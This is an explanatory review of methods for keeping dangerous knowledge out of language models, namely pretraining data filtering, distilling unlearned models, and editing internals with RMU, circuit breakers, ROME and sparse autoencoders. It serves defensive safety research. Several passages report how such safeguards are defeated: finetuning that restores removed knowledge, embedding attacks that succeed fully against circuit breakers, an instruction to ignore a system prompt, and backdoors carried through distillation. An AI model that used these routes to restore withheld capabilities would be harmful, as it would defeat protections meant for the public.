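A model can learn a surprising amount from short passages. GPT-2's training data was in English but had occasional scraps of French, and the model learned some basic French from them.

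Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages, aiming to make them bad at medicine but still good at biology. Only about 23% of the documents contained no medical tokens. Their document classifier labelled 18% of documents as medical, but only half the tokens in those documents were medical. Removing them would discard about one harmless token for every medical one and would miss medical passages in the other documents.

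The researchers tried two ways of dropping a token. In masking, the model still reads the token as context but isn't trained to predict it. Removal also replaces the token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it. To compare filtering by token with filtering by document, they trained 521-million-parameter models at many filter settings, discarding between 3% and 50% of the tokens. For the same loss of medical ability, the models filtered by token lost less of their ability in biology.

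The method needs a label for every token, and people can't label billions of them by hand. Rathi and Radford produced the labels in four steps:

1. They started with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable topic. They used an existing one for Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model from Google.
2. One language model wrote a description of each feature and another judged which descriptions were medical. After discarding unreliable descriptions, they had 600 medical features.
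3. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated any of them, so that it covered all of "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter".
4. They used the labels to train a much smaller classifier, which was cheap enough to run on the whole training set.

The small classifier reads the text in both directions, because whether "virus" is a medical word may depend on what comes after it. On web pages, its F1 score was 0.894. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of target text that a classifier flags with the share of flagged text that is correct. A classifier built on ModernBERT-Large, a bigger and more general model, scored 0.812.

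After filtering, the largest models scored close to chance on two medical exams. Their performance dropped slightly in biology and not measurably in other subjects. Some of their answers were bizarre. When asked how adults usually get botulism, for example, a model trained with masking listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes.

### What the 7,000-fold slowdown measures

Rathi and Radford report that removing tokens caused a compute slowdown of more than 7,000 times on medicine. This describes how far the filtered model is behind, in terms of the computation that its medical ability would normally require. They trained a filtered model with an amount of computation C_f and measured its loss on medical text. Then they used a series of unfiltered models to estimate C_b, the computation at which an unfiltered model has the same loss. The slowdown is:

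slowdown = C_f / C_b

At 1.8 billion parameters, the filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the computation. Filtering whole documents had a smaller effect, equivalent to training with about 1/30 of the computation.

The slowdown grew with the size of the model. Larger models predict medical text better even with filtered data, but they improve less than models trained on unfiltered data, so the gap between the two widens. If this trend continued, filtering would be most effective for the models that people worry about most. Rathi and Radford warn that it might not, because a much larger model could learn a dangerous capability from the few examples that the filter misses. They also tested only models that were small compared with commercial ones.

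The researchers separately measured how hard it would be for an attacker to restore the knowledge, by finetuning the models on medical papers until they matched an unfiltered model. The 7,000-fold figure does not measure the computation this would take. They compared filtering with RMU, the unlearning method that Li and colleagues introduced with WMDP. At the largest size, a model trained with token removal needed 13 times as many finetuning tokens as one unlearned with RMU, a model trained with masking needed three times as many, and one trained with document filtering needed only 1.5 times as many.

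That last result is much less encouraging than EleutherAI's, although both teams filtered whole documents. The experiments differ in too many ways to tell why. Rathi and Radford used smaller models, filtered a broader subject, and measured how well a model predicted text rather than whether it could answer exam questions. EleutherAI's factor of ten may therefore not hold for document filtering in general.

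Rathi and Radford tested the common worry that a model without dangerous knowledge can't recognise a dangerous request well enough to refuse it. They trained their largest models to refuse medical questions and answer everyday ones. The model trained with token removal refused new medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more everyday requests. The document-filtered model refused everyday requests almost as often as medical ones.

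They suggest that a model can easily tell words it has trained on from words it has not, and that this is enough for it to refuse. But small models trained with token filtering were worse than unfiltered ones at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, so a developer might struggle to make a filtered model treat two withheld subjects differently.

### What developers do

According to Rathi and Radford, most leading AI companies do some basic filtering for safety. The companies publish little about it. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) describe an Anthropic experiment in which they used a classifier to find harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then pretrained models from scratch without it. They report that this reduced the models' above-chance accuracy on a test of harmful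 capabilities by 33% in relative terms and preserved useful capabilities.

Filtering lowered accuracy by only 2.9 points, from 33.7% to 30.8%, according to a summary of *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. If guessing scores 25%, as on a four-option test, filtering cut the model's lead over guessing by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. The unfiltered model already scored low, so this is only modest evidence about more capable models.

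OpenAI filtered the pretraining data of its open-weight model gpt-oss for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", according to documentation quoted by Fortune (2025). It reused filters from earlier work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material. But as EleutherAI points out, OpenAI did not explain how the filter worked, how much it removed or how much difference it made. Stella Biderman, who had the original idea for *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that companies keep quiet about pretraining for competitive reasons and because they worry about copyright claims.

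Developers also still use refusal training for open-weight models. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model that anyone can download. Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests on average, but finetuning removes this kind of safeguard more easily than any other.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls filtering effective against some unwanted capabilities, but notes that it is expensive, makes errors and can lower a dataset's quality. It says filtering suits broad areas of knowledge better than narrow behaviours, which fits with the weaker results from filtering out toxic text.

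### Filters mislabel text

A filter can remove harmless text or miss dangerous text. *Deep Ignorance* gives some odd examples of the first error. Even with the classifier's review, the filter removed an encyclopaedia entry on a 2020 college basketball tournament cancelled because of COVID-19, a news report on oil prices during the pandemic, and a programmer's question about making software harder to reverse-engineer.

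Removing harmless text by mistake seems to do little damage. EleutherAI was surprised that models still did well on general tests after losing so much of it, and concluded that removing too little is the more common danger. But general tests such as MMLU would hardly detect the loss of a specialist subject, so a model might keep its score and still be worse at helping a vaccine researcher.

The number of missed documents is harder to estimate. The keyword list's 98% success rate comes from a labelled test set of mostly scientific papers and rewritten versions of them. EleutherAI did not measure the error rate on the real training data, because labelling enough of it would have been too hard. The classifier was also trained only on English text, so its performance in other languages is uncertain.

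Rathi and Radford deliberately flipped some of their classifier's labels to see how errors affect filtering. When there were few errors, even a small increase made filtering much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by removing more text. A large enough model can still learn the wanted subjects from what is left, but it will be somewhat worse at everything.

A better classifier would solve only part of the problem. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) argues that keywords can't separate hazardous from harmless knowledge because the two share vocabulary, concepts and causal structures. In support of this, over half of what the keyword list in *Deep Ignorance* flagged in the test set was harmless. Classifiers that use context do better, and the small loss of biology knowledge in the medical experiment suggests that they can separate even closely related subjects fairly well.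 But some passages are useful to both a vaccine researcher and a weapon maker, and even with perfectly accurate labels, the developer has to decide which use matters more.

### Each new target needs a new training run

Filtering works only on a model that the developer has not yet trained. If someone later discovers that a different body of knowledge is dangerous, the developer has to filter the data again and repeat pretraining. A $476,000 computing contract covered all of EleutherAI's pretraining runs for the project, and those models were far smaller than commercial ones. Beam used about 150 times as much computation as one of those runs, judging by the number of tokens and the parameters active for each token.

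Developers can reduce this cost by filtering for several subjects at once and updating the filter whenever they train a new model. They can't save much by starting the filtering later in training. When Rathi and Radford started it 40% of the way through, it was about ten times less effective.

Because most of the benefit comes from filtering early, Rathi and Radford suggest that a company could train a filtered model for the public, then teach a copy the withheld material for trusted users instead of training a second model from scratch. They expect this to be reasonably cheap for the developer but still expensive for an attacker. Both would be doing the same kind of training, so the difference depends largely on the attacker having less data and computing power.

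Filtering doesn't help with a model that already exists. If its developers find a new danger after pretraining and can't afford to pretrain again, they have to remove the knowledge from the trained model.

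## The case for distilling an unlearned model into a new one

In the Korean experiment, a randomly initialized model trained to copy the oracle's outputs relearned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did. A developer who discovers a dangerous capability after pretraining has no oracle to copy, but an ordinary unlearning method can suppress the capability and produce a model that behaves roughly as an oracle would. Lee and colleagues therefore tested whether a new model trained to copy the suppressed one would lack the capability.

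A student distilled from a suppressed model is unlikely to acquire the suppressed capability, because it never receives the teacher's weights, only its next-token probabilities. Training builds whatever mechanisms the student needs to reproduce those probabilities. Suppose the suppressed teacher guesses almost at random whenever it reads Korean. The mechanisms that used to predict Korean may still be in its weights, but they no longer affect its outputs, so nothing in the loss leads training to build them in the student.

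The argument assumes that the hidden mechanisms leave little trace in the teacher's outputs. If some Korean still shows, the student can learn it.

### Suppress first, then copy

Unlearn-and-Distill first suppresses the unwanted capability. Lee and colleagues tried three ways of doing this. GradDiff (gradient difference) trains the model to predict the retain set better and the forget set worse. MaxEnt (maximum entropy) pushes the model's predictions on the forget set towards equal probability for every token. RMU scrambles the model's activations on the forget set.

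In only 100 steps, MaxEnt raised the model's loss on Korean from 3.47 to 12.38, while its loss on English rose only from 4.94 to 4.99. A model that gave equal probability to all of the vocabulary's tokens, of which there are about 256,000, would have a loss of ln 256,000 ≈ 12.45, so the suppressed model was close to pure guessing in Korean.

The experimenters then trained a randomly initialized student with the same architecture to match the suppressed model's probabilities. They used the original pretraining text, including the Korean, and trained for as many steps as in pretraining.

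In both the language and arithmetic settings, the students relearned the lost capability much more slowly than their suppressed teachers, and some were nearly as slow as the oracle. The quality of the teacher's suppression seems to limit how well the student does. The student that copied the RMU model in arithmetic did worst. Its teacher still answered 6.8% of multiplication and division questions correctly, compared with 1.3% for the MaxEnt teacher, and had lost more of its ability to add and subtract.

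Lee and colleagues stress that their method needs labels for less than 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering needs a label for every document. This advantage is smaller than it sounds, because EleutherAI's classifier also learned from a small labelled sample, and running the whole filter added less than 1% to the compute used for training.

More usefully, the developer can test the teacher before training the student. If the suppressed model still answers dangerous questions, or has lost too much knowledge of ordinary biology, the developer can adjust the suppression and try again. With data filtering, the developer sees the effects only after pretraining.

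Training the student costs about as much as training the original model. But developers often distil a large model into a smaller one anyway, because the smaller one is cheaper to run, and suppressing the harmful capability in the teacher first would add little to the cost. Lee and colleagues tested only students of the same size as their teachers, so applying their results to smaller students is an extrapolation. The student would also have to start from random weights, because one already pretrained on unfiltered text would have learned the dangerous knowledge from that text.

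### Damaging the weights instead of replacing them

A student model that starts from random weights has to relearn everything. To save some of this work, Lee and colleagues proposed UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), which damages a copy of the suppressed model with noise, then repairs it by training it to match the suppressed model's outputs. The damage is meant to break the hidden capability along with everything else, and the repair is meant to restore only what appears in those outputs.

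The damage follows one formula, which applies to every weight:

new weight = (1 − α) × suppressed weight + α × β × noise

The noise is a random number of the kind used to initialise a new network. The setting α, between 0 and 1, controls how much of the old weight to discard, and β controls the size of the noise. The copy is unchanged when α = 0. If α and β are both 1, it is a new random network, and the method is the same as Unlearn-and-Distill.

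Suppose a weight is 0.050 and its random number is −0.030. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, the new weight is:

(0.4 × 0.050) + (0.6 × 0.1 × −0.030) = 0.0200 − 0.0018 = 0.0182

The weight shrinks to just over a third of its old value, and nearly all of the change comes from the shrinking rather than the noise. This fits with Lee and colleagues' finding that raising α made the models consistently slower to relearn, while changing β made less difference. Setting β to zero, so that the weights shrink but receive no noise, could also work.

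### What the extra computation buys

A more heavily damaged model takes longer to repair, so α trades computation for robustness. To measure the trade, Lee and colleagues placed each model on a scale between suppression alone and perfect filtering:

robustness = (P_UNDO − P_suppressed) / (P_filtered − P_suppressed)

Each P is a model's performance on the unwanted task after relearning. Suppose that after relearning, the suppressed model scores 90% on multiplication and division, the filtered model 50% and the UNDO model 60%. The UNDO model's robustness is then (60 − 90) / (50 − 90) = 0.75. A score of 0 means that the damage and repair added no robustness, and a score of 1 means that the model resists relearning as well as one trained on filtered data.

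Compute was measured as the number of training steps divided by the number needed to train the filtered model. Repair stopped when the model had regained 95% of its teacher's performance on the wanted task, or after one full pass through the pretraining data.

In the language setting, robustness rose roughly in line with the computation spent, and even α = 0.2 helped noticeably. In arithmetic, robustness did not improve meaningfully until α reached about 0.55. With α = 0.6, the repair used about 35% of the pretraining data for language and 20% for arithmetic. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as perfect filtering while using 60–80% of the computation.

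Counting steps somewhat understates the computation UNDO needs, because the teacher also has to process the text in each step of distillation. By the usual rule of thumb, this adds about a third to the computation if the two models are the same size, so 60–80% of the steps is 80–107% of the computation. A developer could still use less computation by accepting less robustness or using a faster method of distillation.

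Distilling an unlearned model into a new one takes much of the compute that unlearning was originally meant to save. This may be unavoidable. If a capability depends on weights that also support many others, breaking it damages much of the model, and the developer has to repair the other capabilities with further training. Even after heavy damage, that repair could bring the unwanted capability back, so the developer still has to run a relearning test at the end.

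UNDO beat the methods that need less compute in these small experiments. Two of those methods, sharpness-aware minimisation and RepNoise, were designed to resist relearning. Sharpness-aware minimisation searches for weights whose outputs barely change when the weights are altered slightly, and RepNoise adds noise to the activations on unwanted material. Longer finetuning removed much of their protection, but less of UNDO's.

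### The test on hazardous knowledge

Lee and colleagues also tried UNDO on WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions, using Gemma-2-2B, an open-weight model from Google with about two billion weights. They suppressed the knowledge with MaxEnt or RMU, shrank every weight by a quarter (α = 0.25, β = 0) and repaired the model. They then attacked it by finetuning with different data, formats and learning rates, and judged the method by the most successful attack.

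UNDO slowed relearning in every case, but it lowered the model's MMLU score by 4.88% on average. Other methods achieved a similar balance between robustness and general ability, so UNDO no longer had the clear lead it had in the small experiments.

Lee and colleagues blame a lack of training. They repaired the model with 300 million tokens, which is 0.015% of the two trillion that Google used to pretrain it. They also had no access to Google's training data, so they used a mixture of web pages, Wikipedia and artificial conversations. With so little repair, heavier damage was out of the question:

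| α | MMLU after repair |
|---|---|
| 0 (undamaged) | 55% |
| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25% |

The last score is what a model would get by guessing. In the small experiments, repairing this much damage took 20–35% of the pretraining data. For Gemma, that would be 400 to 700 billion tokens, more than a thousand times what Lee and colleagues used.

Their explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't show that more repair would restore UNDO's lead. It is also harder to make a teacher that has lost hazardous biology but kept ordinary biology, because the two overlap so much. Any flaw in the teacher passes to the student.

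### What a teacher's probabilities can leak

A developer might wonder whether they could skip the suppression step by filtering the dangerous documents out of the distillation text and training the student to copy the original model on the rest.

The difficulty is that a teacher's probabilities contain more information than the text. Suppose a harmless article mentions that a company's secret sauce contains vinegar. Where the word "vinegar" appears, a teacher that has learned the recipe may also give high probabilities to the other ingredients. A student that copies those probabilities can learn the other ingredients, even though the article never lists them.

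Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, showed how much can leak in this way. They had GPT-2 memorise 6,000 random number sequences, each with a label chosen at random from 1,000 possibilities. They then trained a student to match this teacher's probabilities over all 1,000 labels. A student trained on 80% of the sequences gave the right label for 65% of the rest. Guessing would have scored 0.1%, and because the labels were random, the student had no general rule to learn. A student trained on 20% of the sequences scored 21% on the rest.

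Behrens and Zdeborová's result is a reason to suppress the teacher before copying it, but it isn't a direct counterexample to Unlearn-and-Distill, because they did not suppress anything in their teacher. It also suggests that the suppression has to be thorough. A method that blocks obvious questions about pathogens might still leave revealing probabilities in the teacher's outputs on an article about vaccines. Korean is an easy case in this respect, since it rarely appears in the middle of an English sentence.

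### Subliminal learning

A student may also pick up traits that have no apparent connection to its training text. Alex Cloud, who co-led the research on UNDO, reported this effect with other colleagues in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. The experimenters tell the teacher in a prompt that it loves cats, then have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and finetune a student on the rest. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes answers "cat".

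If a student model can pick up its teacher's preferences from lists of numbers, perhaps it can also pick up hidden capabilities from a suppressed teacher's outputs. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) notes that other researchers have transferred some simple capabilities and backdoors (behaviours set off by a trigger) this way.

Cloud and colleagues' explanation is reassuring for Unlearn-and-Distill, because it depends on the teacher and student starting from the same weights. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the student's by a small amount Δ. The two models' outputs then differ by about JΔ, where J is a matrix that records how much each output changes with each weight. If the student takes one training step to reduce the squared difference between the outputs, its weights move by

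step ≈ η Jᵀ J Δ

where η is the learning rate. The overlap between this step and the direction of the teacher is

Δ · step ≈ η |JΔ|²

which is never negative. Matching the teacher on any text therefore tends to move the student's weights towards the teacher's, and the student may acquire traits that have nothing to do with the text. The approximation fails if the models start far apart, and Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that started from different random weights.

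Later research has weakened this conclusion. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) repeated the experiment in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, using versions of Pythia-160M, a small open model, that differed in their starting weights, the order of their pretraining data, or both. They counted a transfer when a student preferred the animal more strongly than all the comparison students, whose teachers had no such preference.

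| Teacher and student | Runs with a transfer | Median increase in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

A shared start made the effect much stronger, but some transfer happened without one.

Tang and colleagues also had students copy the teacher's probabilities, which is closer to what Unlearn-and-Distill does. The preference then passed between different models about as readily as between identical ones, but most of the transfer came from the probabilities of animal names. When they left those names out of the comparison, the transfer fell sharply, and almost none remained when the student was a larger Pythia model.

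This is less worrying for Unlearn-and-Distill than it first appears, because Tang and colleagues' teachers displayed their preference in their probabilities, and suppression is meant to remove this kind of evidence. A capability would undermine the method if it passed from a teacher whose outputs showed no sign of it to a student that started from unrelated weights, but these experiments don't show that happening.

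### A partly damaged copy

UNDO is more exposed, because its student begins as a damaged version of its teacher. From the formula for the damage, the gap between the two is:

Δ = α × (suppressed weights − β × noise)

In the WMDP experiment, β was zero, so the gap was a quarter of the suppressed weights. The overlap calculation implies that the first steps of repair tend to push the student back towards the suppressed weights, which still hold the hidden capability. But a step can move the student towards the teacher overall without restoring the particular weights that a capability needs.

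*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the calculation also describes only the first update near a shared starting point, so it doesn't guarantee the same result over a whole run of distillation. A heavily damaged student starts further from that point and may rebuild its abilities differently. This could be why UNDO needed such a large α in arithmetic, though Lee and colleagues did not test that explanation.

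Noise may help more than shrinking in this respect. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) added the same random noise to a teacher and its student, and subliminal transfer became 1.9 times as strong in one model and 1.3 times in another. They argue that the effect depends on arbitrary quirks that the teacher and student share. UNDO adds noise only to the student, which should make it less like the teacher. Yet β had little influence on relearning in Lee and colleagues' experiments, so shared quirks may matter less for transferring capabilities than for transferring preferences, such as a fondness for cats.

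It is also uncertain how strong subliminal learning is when training changes all of a model's weights, as pretraining does. Nief and colleagues found that the effect vanished in that case and appeared only with LoRA, a kind of finetuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. Tang and colleagues did find it when training all the weights, but in a much smaller model.

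### Evidence from larger models

The strongest results for distillation still come from models with 100 million to 300 million weights, and no one appears to have published a replication near commercial scale. *DUET* (2026) applies a related idea by training a student to imitate a teacher whose prompt makes it withhold knowledge about Harry Potter. An instruction to ignore the prompt raised the teacher's score on questions about the books from 4.5 to 37.6, close to the unrestricted model's 40. The student held up better because it had no prompt to ignore. But this tests resistance to prompts and provides little evidence about whether finetuning would bring the knowledge back.

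Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, may be a large-scale example. In July 2026, Michael Kratsios, a science adviser to the US president, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). The same month, the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart published a *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on a test of turning known browser flaws into working attacks, while the leading American models scored 76.2%. Kimi K3 did not gain full control of the target in any of the 41 tasks, while the American models did so in 20.

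The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain the gap. Anthropic's filters block requests for advanced hacking, so a dataset of Claude's answers would contain plenty of general knowledge and programming but little about attacks. A model trained on it might do well on ordinary tests and badly on hacking.

This is only a hypothesis. Researchers quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) point to a lack of evidence that Moonshot distilled Claude at all. Chinese models have also trailed American ones at hacking since at least early 2025, and Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, so its score needs no special explanation.

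Even if the hypothesis is right, Kimi K3 would be poor evidence for Unlearn-and-Distill. Blocking Claude's answers about hacking would keep them out of the training data, which is closer to filtering than to distilling a teacher whose capabilities have been suppressed.

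## The case for editing a trained model's internals

Distilling a suppressed model into a new one takes about as much compute as pretraining. If researchers could find where a trained model stores a dangerous piece of knowledge, they could instead delete it there and leave the rest unchanged. This idea draws on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how the computations inside a neural network produce its behaviour.

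The argument against finetuning rests on the premise that training adjusts the weights only through the model's outputs. That premise would not apply to methods that work on the internals. A loss that depends on activations can target a hidden mechanism directly, and a direct edit can overwrite the weights that hold it. Some of these methods require a detailed understanding of the model, but the best-known ones need only examples of dangerous text.

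### Pushing activations off course

Li and colleagues introduced RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) with WMDP. Later layers of a model can work only with what earlier layers pass them, so RMU trains an early layer to pass on nonsense whenever the text concerns the forget set.

The experimenters keep a frozen copy of the original model and choose one layer. They also pick a random vector u of length 1, which stays the same throughout training. For each token in the forget set, the loss is:

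forget loss = ‖updated activations − c × u‖²

This is the squared distance between the layer's activations and a meaningless target, whose length is set by the number c. For each token in the retain set, the loss is the squared distance from the frozen copy's activations:

retain loss = ‖updated activations − original activations‖²

Training minimises the forget loss plus α times the retain loss, where α sets how strongly to protect the model's other capabilities. It changes only the chosen layer and the two before it, which saves memory. The forget set contained biology papers and passages about hacking from the code-sharing site GitHub, and the retain set was WikiText.

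| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

These results were far better than those of earlier methods. The most effective of the three that Li and colleagues tried on Zephyr lowered the biology score only to 43.8% and reduced the MMLU score by seven points.

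RMU also did damage that the MMLU average doesn't show. It preserved scores in college biology and computer science but greatly lowered them in virology and computer security, even on introductory material. Li and colleagues note that WikiText gives the model little indication of which virology to keep. They had collected retain sets of harmless biology and computing text, but RMU worked better without them, because training on closely related text brought back some of what the model was meant to lose. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) attributes the damage to RMU disturbing activations regardless of which features they carry, and proposes a more selective version.

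Dang, Pham and colleagues investigated why RMU works in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*. They found that it lowers the highest score the model gives to any next token, so the model is less confident and tends to write nonsense or wrong answers. RMU fails in later layers because activations there are already longer than the target vector, and the forget loss doesn't converge. Their version, Adaptive RMU, makes the target five times as long as the original activations at any layer. At the layer normally used in Zephyr, it reduced the biology score to 23.7%, compared with 28.8% for their run of ordinary RMU, but lowered the MMLU score by 1.8 points more than ordinary RMU did.

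Circuit breaking applies a similar idea to harmful answers of all kinds. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, replaced the random target with a simpler aim, which is to make the new activations point in a direction unrelated to the old ones:

rerouting loss = max(0, cos(original activations, updated activations))

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Taking the maximum of the cosine and zero stops training once the vectors reach a right angle. A retain loss like RMU's protects ordinary conversation.

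The experimenters removed the harmful requests from the training examples and trained on the harmful answers alone. A model with safety training would refuse the requests, so it would never produce the activations that the experimenters wanted to disrupt.

Zou and colleagues tested the models with plain harmful requests and nine kinds of attack. The average share of harmful answers fell from 76.7% to 9.8% for Mistral-7B and from 38.1% to 3.8% for Llama-3-8B, while scores on general tests fell by less than 1%. But Llama refused 6.2% of ordinary user requests, up from 2.2%.

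One of the attacks altered the numbers that represent the input words inside the model, which requires access to the weights. It succeeded against the circuit-broken models 15.7% and 9.6% of the time. Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, raised the success rate to 100% with a few changes to this type of attack. Such attacks may not matter for a model that users reach only through a company's website, but the increase shows how much a robustness score can depend on how hard the testers try.

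Latent adversarial training tries to build in stronger attacks from the start. ("Latent" refers to the activations.) Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, alternated between two steps:

1. Find a small change δ to the activations, no longer than a set limit, that makes the unwanted output as likely as possible.
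2. Hold δ in place and adjust the weights so that the model behaves as intended anyway.

If a hidden mechanism still works, a small change to the model's activations may reactivate it. Training the model to avoid harmful behavior despite such changes should then weaken the mechanism, even if nobody knows which prompt would trigger it.

Adding this to RMU reduced Zephyr's cybersecurity score from 28.4% to 24.4%, about the level of guessing, and slowed relearning somewhat. It also lowered scores by a further 1.2 points on MMLU and 2.1 on AGIEval, a set of questions from human entrance exams. Sheshadri and colleagues say that their results support, but do not confirm, the idea that the method removes the mechanisms behind unwanted behaviour. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position: Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* that adversarial training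 often fails against attacks unlike those used in training.

### Rewriting a stored fact

Unlike these methods, ROME (rank-one model editing) requires knowing where the model stores its knowledge. Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced it in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) as a way to change a single fact.

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" began with causal tracing. The researchers gave the model a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and added noise to the name, so that the model could no longer answer "Paris". They then restored the original activations at one position and layer at a time to see where this brought the answer back. Some of the strongest effects came from restoring middle layers at the last token of the name, particularly the feed-forward part of the layer, which processes each token position separately.

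ROME treats a weight matrix W in this part as a lookup table. When the input is a vector k that represents the Eiffel Tower, the output Wk carries information about it. To move the tower to Rome, the experimenters compute an output v that makes the model answer "Rome", then change the matrix so that k leads to v:

new W = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

C describes how inputs to this matrix usually vary, and Meng and colleagues estimated it from Wikipedia text. The added term is a rank-one matrix, the product of one column of numbers and one row. Multiplying the edited matrix by k gives Wk + (v − Wk), which equals v.

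The formula also shows where side effects come from. In the simplest case, C is the identity matrix and drops out. For some other input j, the output then moves by

(v − Wk) × (j·k) / (k·k)

The edit does not change the output for an input at right angles to k. If another input j has a 5% overlap with k by this measure, its output moves by 5% of the full change. Editing a fact about the Eiffel Tower may therefore slightly affect the model's outputs about other landmarks, and these effects can add up over many edits.

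In GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, edits usually carried over to rewordings of the question and mostly left similar facts unchanged. To delete a fact, a developer could choose a v that leads to an uninformative answer. But in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023) tried deleting facts from GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, and could still recover the information in up to 38% of cases. Traces of the old answers remained in the activations of intermediate layers, and an edit made for one wording did not always cover others.

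Editing facts individually also requires a list of them. MEMIT, a later method, can change thousands of facts at once, but nobody has a complete list of the facts that would help someone make a weapon, and writing one would itself be dangerous.

### Erasing directions and features

Concept erasure targets a whole concept instead of separate facts. If a model's activations on texts about a concept differ on average from its activations on other texts, a simple probe can use the difference to detect the concept. When the difference lies along a single direction d of length 1, an experimenter can remove it from an activation vector x by subtracting the part of x that points that way:

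new x = x − (x·d) d

LEACE, which Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues introduced in 2023, provably prevents linear probes from detecting a concept in a model's activations. It makes the average activations the same for texts with and without the concept, while changing the activations as little as possible. A linear probe scores a text by a weighted sum of its activations, so it gives both groups the same average score whatever weights it uses. No such probe can then predict the concept better than one that ignores the activations.

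Despite this guarantee, a more complicated probe might still detect the concept, and so might later layers of the model. More importantly, erasing information about whether a text concerns virology could leave many of the facts the model knows about virology intact, and make dangerous requests harder for it to recognise. Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE to concepts such as gender, where the aim is to hide the label.

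ELM, a more recent method, finetunes the weights to make the model lose a whole concept. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* compares eight unlearning methods across three model families. A simple change to the prompt restored an ELM model's accuracy to 57.3%, while RMU withstood the prompts well.

Sparse autoencoders, which Rathi and Radford used to label medical tokens, offer a finer division of what a model represents. The autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of learned directions, using only a few of its thousands of directions for any one token:

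x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each direction d is a feature, and each f is how strongly that feature is active. Once researchers know what a feature represents, they can clamp it, which means replacing its f with a value they choose while the model runs. For example, if a feature for viral genetics has a value of 8, clamping it to −20 subtracts 28 times its direction from the activations.

In *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models* (2024), Farrell and colleagues tried this on WMDP's biology questions, using Google's Gemma models with about two billion weights. Setting features to zero had little effect, so they had to set them to negative values. Changing a single feature this way could remove the ability to answer some questions with little damage outside biology. Covering more topics required changing several features at once, which caused side effects at least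 as bad as RMU's.

*Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) describes clamping that takes effect only when chosen features are active, and reports that this made Gemma-2-2B worse at harmful questions while keeping its performance on harmless ones. It also criticises RMU for changing the weights in ways nobody can interpret. With clamping, a developer can at least see which features an intervention affects, and can undo it.

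The need for negative values is a warning sign, because if a feature held the knowledge, setting it to zero should have been enough. Pushing it far below zero puts the model in a state that rarely occurs in training, which resembles what RMU does with a random vector.

*Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* reports that after a single French feature was suppressed in Gemma 3, the model stopped producing French but could still understand it, and its MMLU score was unaffected. The model would have passed an unlearning test that measured only French output.

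Clamping also leaves the weights unchanged, so anyone who downloads the model can run it without the clamp. PISCES, a method from 2025, avoids this problem by using features to edit the weights. It breaks down the vectors that the feed-forward layers write into the activations, finds the parts that correspond to a concept, and subtracts them. In reported tests on versions of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, it erased concepts only modestly more thoroughly than other methods, but it was much better at sparing related knowledge and resisting relearning.

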